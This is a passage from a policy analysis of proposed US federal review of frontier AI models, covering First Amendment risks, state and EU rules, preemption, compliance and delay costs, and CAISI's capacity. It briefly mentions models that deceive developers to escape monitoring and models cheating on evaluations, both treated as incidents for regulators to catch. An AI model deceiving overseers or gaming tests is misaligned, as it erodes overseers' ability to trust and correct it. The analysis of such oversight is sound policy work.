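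The July version of FRONTIER also let state attorneys general receive reports and sue over violations. They could then enforce the law even if a president who disliked it did not, so developers that complied would have less reason to fear that rivals could ignore the rules unpunished. But more officials could also take developers to court.

### Free-speech challenges

Courts could strike down part of a new law under the First Amendment after companies had planned around it. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that export licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional restraint of this kind. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the question was never settled.

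It is unclear whether an AI model counts as speech. People can't read a model's weights and use them to explain ideas to each other, as they can with source code. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of a case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Open-weight developers would probably have the best argument that their models are speech, because they publish them instead of selling access to them.

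MONITOR would be the most exposed of the three bills to a court challenge because it would require permission for every advanced model. If a court suspended the law while hearing a challenge, developers might not know for a year or more whether they needed approval. Companies that had already paid for approval would have an expense that their rivals had avoided.

The same case law gives Congress a reason to bind the reviewer tightly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide within a short fixed period, go to court itself to ban a film, and get a prompt ruling. If judges applied that test to AI models, an approval law with no deadline would probably fail. FRONTIER's emergency orders meet part of the test, since they expire and the Secretary must justify them at a hearing, but the developer has to request the hearing. ARI's 72-hour order comes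 closer because the government would have to go to court first.

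## Whether a federal review would replace state and European rules

Even a federal reviewer that followed clear rules would be only one of several authorities over a frontier developer. California and the European Union already regulate frontier models, and New York and Illinois will join them in January 2027. A federal review would reduce the overlap only if it displaced the other rules or if the other regulators accepted its results; otherwise it would add another layer of regulation.

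### What the three states and Europe require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, calls it the third law in what appears to be a deliberately coordinated set, after California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

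State and European rules require much of the same paperwork. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that all nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the transparency rules in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to California's, so a developer can use nearly the same documents in all three states. The details below come mainly from CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

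| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | At least 10^25 operations for the heaviest duties, plus smaller models that officials designate |
| Harm the law is aimed at | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | Much broader, including threats to fundamental rights |
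| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside examination | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

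The Future of Privacy Forum gives Illinois's incident-reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days. Both wrote before the governor signed the law, and one may have used an older draft. A developer could meet either deadline by reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours.

Europe's rules differ more, partly because their heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. On those figures, Europe's heaviest duties would reach about six times as many models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The AI Act describes these compulsory duties only broadly, and the EU's code of practice fills in the details for companies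 that choose to sign it.

The code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a federal review of catastrophic risks would produce only some of the evidence European officials want. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a developer could pass an American review and still lose its European customers.

Small differences in how rules define a reportable incident can create extra work for developers. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights but harm nobody. Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws generally require a report of such a theft only if it causes actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so the developer might not have to tell the states. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte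 and Trahan, would have required a federal report even without harm. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. If both the federal and state rules had applied, developers would have had to check each event against two different lists.

### How varied the patchwork is

Critics of state regulation often call it a "patchwork". Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, warned Congress that many states could import European-style rules. An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, explains why state rules would be worse for AI than for farming. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs whose meat will go to California, but a developer can't afford to train a separate model for each state. If one state made developers change how they train models, the change would affect customers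 everywhere.

That is a good argument against conflicting rules on training, but the three frontier laws contain few such rules. They mostly require documents and reports, which a developer can produce for a single model, and the requirements for those documents are light. Bullock reports that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. Such a law creates little uncertainty for developers, though it may not improve safety much.

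The laws also became more alike as legislators revised them. An early version of New York's RAISE would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, and California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and later removed it. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the two states' laws at first differed markedly in their definitions, duties and penalties. A March 2026 amendment then brought RAISE into line with California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes RAISE as harmonising with existing rules rather than adding to a patchwork.

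The state laws still differ in some ways. Only Illinois requires an audit. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep a current record of their ownership on file with the state, and California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in ways that New York does not. A pending Michigan bill would differ more. It would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year, and it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

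Most of the variety is in AI laws that don't address catastrophic risks. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, on subjects such as chatbots for children and automated decisions about jobs. A hospital or bank that uses AI may well find these hard to follow, but a federal review of catastrophic risks would not replace them. Even if critics are right about the patchwork as a whole, that may not give Congress a reason to set up a safety review.

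The three frontier laws may also diverge later. New York's financial regulator can write rules under RAISE, and Bullock expects states to pass stricter laws between 2027 and 2029 as AI becomes more capable. A developer can cope with today's state rules fairly easily, but they may become stricter and differ more.

### Attempts to displace state law

Congress can make a federal review replace state rules through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It first considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have put little in their place, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, so developers had to prepare to obey them while the federal government challenged them. In March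 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state rules on AI development, calling such development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update.

Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers would face federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits. States could keep laws that apply to everyone and laws about how companies offer or use a model after its release.

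The two sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". But their limit on state laws would have expired after three years, within the planning period of a company building a data centre.

The draft also left unclear which state laws it would displace. It covered those "specifically regulating" the development of a model, a phrase that Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law. He thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice. For example, an Idaho law on chatbot safety is written to regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but a court might strike it down if those companies could comply only by changing how a model is trained.

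Bullock compares this to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not use a ban on selling certain meat to regulate slaughterhouses. That ruling came in January 2012, three years after California's rule took effect. A similar dispute over the AI draft could have lasted as long as the preemption.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock considered the draft's safety rules the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but thought its broad preemption would make the law do more harm than good. He would accept narrower preemption, with federal transparency, reporting and audit rules replacing only the state rules on the same subjects.

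The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction in July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption covered only the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this version had no expiry date and could still affect laws protecting patients and consumers. Permanent preemption on a narrow subject would be easier for a developer to plan around than the three-year version, but ARI objected to that permanence because states could not respond if the federal rules proved too weak.

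By December, all three frontier bills before Congress left stronger state laws in place. Federal law would then be a minimum, like the federal minimum wage, but safety laws are harder to rank than wages. Illinois requires a yearly audit of every large developer, whereas FRONTIER's July text required one every six months but only for the biggest companies. Each is stronger in one respect, and a developer might have to comply with both until a court decided which law counted as stronger. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would override state laws instead, so developers also can't tell which approach Congress will choose.

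### The gap before federal tests exist

Preemption can take effect in a day, but a testing programme takes years to build. In a June analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warned that Congress could end state rules before the federal ones worked. Khan argues that the federal system must be complete when the state laws end for preemption to deliver the certainty that OpenAI promises. California's law is already in force, but CAISI has not yet developed some of the tests the blueprint relies on.

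ARI made the same objection to FRONTIER's July text, which would have preempted state laws immediately even though the market for private auditors would take years to develop. If Congress had passed that text in June 2027, it would have cancelled Illinois's first audits, due in 2028. The largest developers might not have needed a federal assessment until the end of 2028 or later, and a developer with $1 billion in revenue would have been too small to need one.

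Developers would have less paperwork during such a gap, but the government would not necessarily be more predictable. Officials worried about a new model would have fewer published risk assessments and audits to consult, and might fall back on the improvised measures of June 2026.

Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty began. Disclosure duties could become federal first, and audit duties could follow once there were enough licensed auditors. This would be less convenient for developers than a fixed date, because the timing would depend on how fast officials worked, but one set of rules would always be in force.

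Khan also points out that OpenAI's proposal would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" without defining the phrase. Unless Congress defined it precisely, companies and states could spend years in court over whether particular state laws address frontier safety or ordinary consumer protection.

### Accepting another authority's work

States can also reduce duplication by treating compliance with a federal rule as compliance with their own. SB 53 allows this for incident reports if the federal rule is roughly as strict, but not for safety frameworks or the reports that accompany new models. If New York adopted a similar test and kept its 72-hour deadline, a federal rule with a 15-day deadline would probably not qualify.

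Audits may be easier to combine. Bullock notes that the Illinois law requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and that audits follow generally accepted standards. He considers this too vague to guarantee good audits, but the loose wording could let a federally licensed auditor meet the federal and Illinois requirements with one audit, if the report covered what Illinois requires. OpenAI's blueprint calls for common standards that would let one audit serve several jurisdictions. Those standards do not exist yet, and Khan warns that a single set would be easier for the industry to shape.

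Governments can do something similar across borders through mutual recognition, in which they accept some of each other's work. American and European medicines regulators, for example, accept each other's factory inspections, but each still decides whether to approve a drug. With AI, a developer could run one hacking test on a model and submit the result in Washington, London and Brussels, and each government could still set its own passing score.

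Britain would be the easier partner. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have already worked together to assess Kimi K3. Because the British institute's tests are voluntary, recognition would spare developers some repeated testing but would not remove a legal duty. In Europe, recognition could help developers meet a legal duty, but only for hazards that both sides cover, such as hacking and biological weapons. Developers would still need separate evidence on manipulation and fundamental rights.

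The Great American AI Act would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to form "alliances or coalitions" with friendly governments on technical standards and other matters. Shared standards would make it easier for governments to accept each other's tests, but the provision, as Bullock describes it, would not have required them to. Secrecy is another obstacle, because European officials could hardly rely on a result from the classified process in the June 2026 order if they were not allowed to see how Americans had obtained it.

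Recognition also depends on trust, which can disappear after an accident. American and European aviation regulators normally rely heavily on each other's work when they certify aircraft, but after the two 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator insisted on its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did. Foreign officials would probably likewise accept American results for a routine update to an AI model, but they would be most likely to repeat the tests on a model that had alarmed them.

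## What a review would cost developers

Staff, tests and audits would probably be the smallest part of what a federal review costs a large developer. Revenue lost while the developer waits to release a model could be several times larger, and so could the cost of safeguards that make the model less useful. The length of the wait would depend heavily on how many examiners the government hired.

### Staff, tests and audits

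Official estimates often count what a law costs the government but not what it costs companies. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year of SB 53 and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. The committee gave no figure for developers. Its estimate was also based on a July 2025 draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a requirement that is not in the final law.

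One federal estimate did cover companies' costs, but only for paperwork. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies training the largest models or running the largest computing clusters. It expected the reports to take about 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry, which comes to $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. The proposal never took effect, and companies would have had to describe their tests but not run new ones.

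The European Commission's 2021 estimates for the AI Act cover systems other than frontier models, such as software that screens job applicants. For a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, the Commission expected compliance work to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The percentage does not carry over to frontier models, because a risk report on a model that cost $1 billion to train would not cost $50 million or more to write.

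Running a test is cheap compared with building one. A hundred attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range would cost about $17,000, but the institute spent five months building the range. In a May 2026 estimate of the cost of CAISI's work, the think tank IFP allotted $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. Running tests also takes skilled staff, who have to try different set-ups to bring out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its output to check whether it really solved the problem.

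By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to a NIST count repeated in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. If that took two years at $15 million a year, the government spent at most $750,000 per evaluation on average, and probably much less because CAISI also did other work. This rough ceiling excludes what the developers spent, and an evaluation that officials had to defend in court could cost far more.

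The cost of giving examiners secure access is harder to estimate. Some tests need the model's weights, and if those were stolen from a government computer, the developer could lose far more than it spent on the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. But the cluster would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments, and the proposal cites a warning that no existing data centre or AI lab is secure enough. The proposal estimates that setting up a larger CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million. In a separate proposal, the Federation argues that federally funded research centres could do some of the work at a manageable cost because they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

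Developers would bear more of this cost if examiners worked inside the companies, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, and would pay more still if officials also set security standards. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to improve security at AI companies. They expected compulsory government standards to give the most protection and burden the industry most, through inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and officials' attempts to break in.

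To illustrate with invented figures, a large developer might assign 30 people to the review at $700,000 each, pay an outside auditor $5 million and pay the government $3 million in fees. The total would be $29 million a year, or about 0.06% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be under 0.3%.

### What developers already spend

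The cost of a review to a developer is only the spending it adds to what the developer would have spent anyway. The largest developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish safety frameworks. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Six companies also promised in the September accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. If such a company already pays $5 million for a yearly audit and a new law requires one every six months, the law adds only the $5 million a year for the second audit.

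Supporters of SB 53 made a similar argument about California's rules. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the bill's demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). A sponsor has an incentive to understate the burden, but xAI's ability to comply with a short, general document suggests the claim was roughly accurate. The burden could still grow because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, California has not settled how detailed the frameworks must be.

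Outsiders can't calculate precisely how much a mandatory federal review would add to developers' testing costs, because they can't read the August framework and don't know how much testing the companies have already accepted. Developers can also cut back voluntary testing when money is short. A statute would take away that flexibility, a loss that wouldn't appear in any budget.

### What a delay costs

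A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model that would raise it by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. Waiting 30 days to release the model would cost the developer about $205 million in revenue ($2.5 billion × 30 ÷ 365), seven times the hypothetical yearly budget for staff, audits and fees. The table varies the added revenue and the length of the wait, starting with the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview.

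| Gain in annual revenue | 13 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18 million | $41 million | $123 million | $247 million |
| 5% | $89 million | $205 million | $616 million | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | $356 million | $822 million | $2.5 billion | $4.9 billion |

These figures overstate the lost profit because serving customers takes a lot of computing, and a developer waiting for approval can use those chips for something else. If serving the model would have used half the revenue, the 30-day delay would cost about $103 million.

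A delay may also postpone revenue instead of destroying it. Suppose the model would earn $2.5 billion over a year before its successor replaced it. If the successor arrives on a fixed date, the developer loses 30 days of sales, or about $205 million. If the successor is 30 days late too, the model still sells for a full year, and the developer receives the $2.5 billion a month later. At an interest rate of 10%, that costs about $20 million. The loss could also exceed $205 million, for example if a bank signs a two-year contract with a rival during the wait.

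The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether rivals wait too. Suppose four-fifths of the expected gain would come from rivals' customers and one-fifth from new spending on AI. If every developer waits 30 days, the developer in this example wins customers from its rivals a month later, but it also keeps its own customers a month longer when a rival improves. The industry mainly loses a month of new spending, or about $41 million in this example. The loss would be larger if customers switched to exempt or foreign models that did not have to wait.

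The review would add less delay if the examiner worked alongside the developer's own testers. If the developer's final tests take 20 days, a 30-day review that starts at the same time would add ten days and cost about $68 million in lost revenue. A fair comparison should also subtract the delays that officials would have caused under the ad hoc regime, but two cases are too few to estimate their average length.

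Developers' revenue doesn't measure how a review affects everyone else. A hospital that would have gained more from the model than it paid for it loses that benefit during the delay, while a review that prevents a serious attack saves money for people who never bought the model. A full cost-benefit analysis would need to include both effects, and neither can be estimated reliably without knowing what the delayed model can do.

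### Changes to the model

An examiner might require safeguards before accepting a model, and these can cost the developer money for as long as the model is on sale. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers described classifiers that screened requests to Claude and its answers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. If a model cost $1 billion a year to run, they would add $237 million a year, more than the revenue lost in the 30-day example. Later versions added much less computing.

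A filter that refuses harmless requests, as Fable's new classifier sometimes does, can cost a developer more in lost business than in computing. If a stricter filter drove away customers worth 0.5% of revenue, the company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $250 million a year. If an examiner wanted an ability removed from the model itself, the developer might have to repeat part of the training.

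Nobody can soundly estimate these costs until the examiner sets a standard. Developers would add some safeguards anyway, to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits, so only the safeguards they add because of the review count toward its cost. A review that required little beyond current practice would therefore add almost nothing to what developers spend on safeguards.

### CAISI's budget and staff

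The wait also depends on whether CAISI has enough staff. The $15 million budget cited in Sexton's proposal for Third Way was partly borrowed. According to IFP, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, which may be why an Associated Press report in November put the allocation at only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

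| Budget | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Current voluntary testing and standards work |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster tests of frontier models and more work on Chinese ones |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | All of CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan |
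| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus setup | Secure testing, emergency assessments and research |
| Sexton | At least $100 million | Reviewing models, or supporting licensed private auditors |

A bigger budget for CAISI has support in both parties. Sexton takes his $100 million figure from an early draft of the Great American AI Act and from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The institute complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that CAISI has neither a statute nor appropriate funding.

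These budgets may be too small for a mandatory review. IFP estimated the cost of the tasks in the AI Action Plan, which did not ask CAISI to decide whether companies could release their models. IFP also assumed that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so engineers could build them first and then move to other work. But the hacking tests of 2026 lasted only months. If examiners have to keep rebuilding their tests, the $24.6 million for tests and standards, IFP's largest item, would probably have to rise.

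Hiring may be harder than finding the money. IFP assumes a technical employee would earn about $195,000 and cost $350,000 with overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people and nothing else. It says senior researchers would need more than the normal federal pay limit. The office fired a new director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The Federation of American Scientists expects an expanded CAISI to need at least 18 months to reach full capacity, even if work starts at once.

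Demand could grow faster than that. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in November that Google had released four models in seven weeks. If Google kept up that pace and each model needed a 30-day review, it would have an average of about 2.4 models under review at a time (4 × 30 ÷ 49). The examiner would need at least three teams for Google alone. Some of the models might fall below the legal threshold, and Google could ask for a joint review of closely related ones, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others would be applying too.

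### How a queue makes a fixed wait uncertain

Even if every review takes exactly 30 days, a developer will wait longer than that when other models are ahead of its own. Suppose a single team reviews one model at a time and receives applications at random times. If the team is busy for a share *b* of the year, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as 30 × *b* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*)) days. That wait is 15 days if the team is busy half the year, and 135 days if it is busy 90% of the year.

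| How busy the team is | Average time from application to decision | Standard deviation | Average revenue delayed, at $6.8 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 30 days | 0 days | $205 million |
| 50% of the time | 45 days | 23 days | $308 million |
| 80% of the time | 90 days | 69 days | $616 million |
| 90% of the time | 165 days | 145 days | $1.1 billion |

The law and the examiners' speed are the same in every row. At an 80% workload, the team is free for a fifth of the year, yet the average developer waits three months and can't predict the answer date to within two months. About one more application a year raises the workload to 90% and adds 75 days to the average wait. Under an approval regime, a small error in the government's forecast of demand could therefore make a predictable review unpredictable.

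Real applications might bunch together more than random ones, because developers often respond to each other's releases. If an office with three teams and no backlog received nine models in the same week, three developers would wait 30 days, three would wait 60 and three would wait 90.

A larger office can start reviews sooner even if its staff are just as busy. With three teams sharing one queue, each working 80% of the time, the average wait before a review starts falls from 60 days to about 17. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted six models a year, the 30 reviews would keep three teams busy 82% of the time. IFP's $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring would pay for about 39 people, or 13 per team if they worked only on reviews. A fourth team would seem unnecessary in most months, but it would shorten the queue considerably when several models arrived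 together.

A longer queue would mean some loss of public protection under OpenAI's proposal, whereas an approval requirement without an effective deadline would make developers wait. Officials could review the most important models first, but then each developer's review date would depend on how important officials considered its rivals' models. Taking applications in order and publishing the length of the queue would at least let developers anticipate the delay.

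### Large firms, newcomers and open models

A large developer would lose the most money from a delay but could bear it most easily. It can keep selling its older models, and because it usually has several products in development, it can sometimes rearrange its launches around a late decision.

A start-up may have no product other than the model under review. For example, it might raise $150 million, spend $110 million training its first frontier model and then spend $10 million a month on everything else. It would have enough money for four months after training. A 30-day review would take a quarter of that time, and the 165-day average wait in the last row of the table would last longer than the money. The start-up could try to raise more, but investors would have to value a company that might not be allowed to sell its only model.

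Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a newcomer's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue but 2% for one that has just reached $500 million. A company slightly below a threshold would have a reason to stay there. California makes the jump in requirements smaller by requiring a shorter report from developers that pass its computing threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue. A federal law could similarly phase in its requirements, or pay for a start-up's first review. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint does not settle who would pay for compliance.

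A review would affect open-weight developers differently. Some give their models away to attract customers to other products, so the revenue calculation captures little of what they would lose from a delay. It also leaves out the people who would have used the model for free. An examiner would have good reason to take longer over an open model, because, as the Center for a New American Security warns in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), taking back a dangerous ability after release would be virtually impossible. A developer whose model failed the review might still sell access to it through its own servers, but would lose whatever it had hoped to gain by publishing the weights.

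### Fees and automated compliance

Developers could pay for a faster review, as drug companies do. The hypothetical large company loses about $6.8 million in revenue for each day its model waits, so IFP's full $84 million budget equals the revenue lost in about 12 days of delay to that one model. Large developers would therefore gain from paying for more examiners if the money shortened their waits by even a few days each.

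How the government divided the cost of reviews would matter most to newcomers. If 30 reviews a year shared a $100 million budget equally, each would cost $3.3 million, which is trivial for Google but a third of a month's spending for the start-up above. A fee based on revenue would charge the start-up almost nothing. Fees would also make the examiner depend on money from the companies it examines, although a compulsory fee paid to the government gives a developer less influence than choosing and paying its own auditor. Fees can't help much while the office struggles to keep its leaders or new examiners wait for security clearances.

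AI may reduce the cost of compliance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply, and suggest that some rules should take effect only once such tools exist. AI systems could already draft a risk report or search test records for signs of cheating. For a large developer, though, compliance work is the smallest of the three costs, and even if AI did that work, the developer would still have to wait for a decision.

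Automation would shorten the wait only if the examiner used it too. An AI system that read the hundreds of pages of output from each test could let one team handle more models, and the queue table shows how much even a little spare capacity shortens the wait. The examiner would have to be sure that the system did not overlook cheating by the model under review, and using it would create a conflict of interest if the same company had made both.
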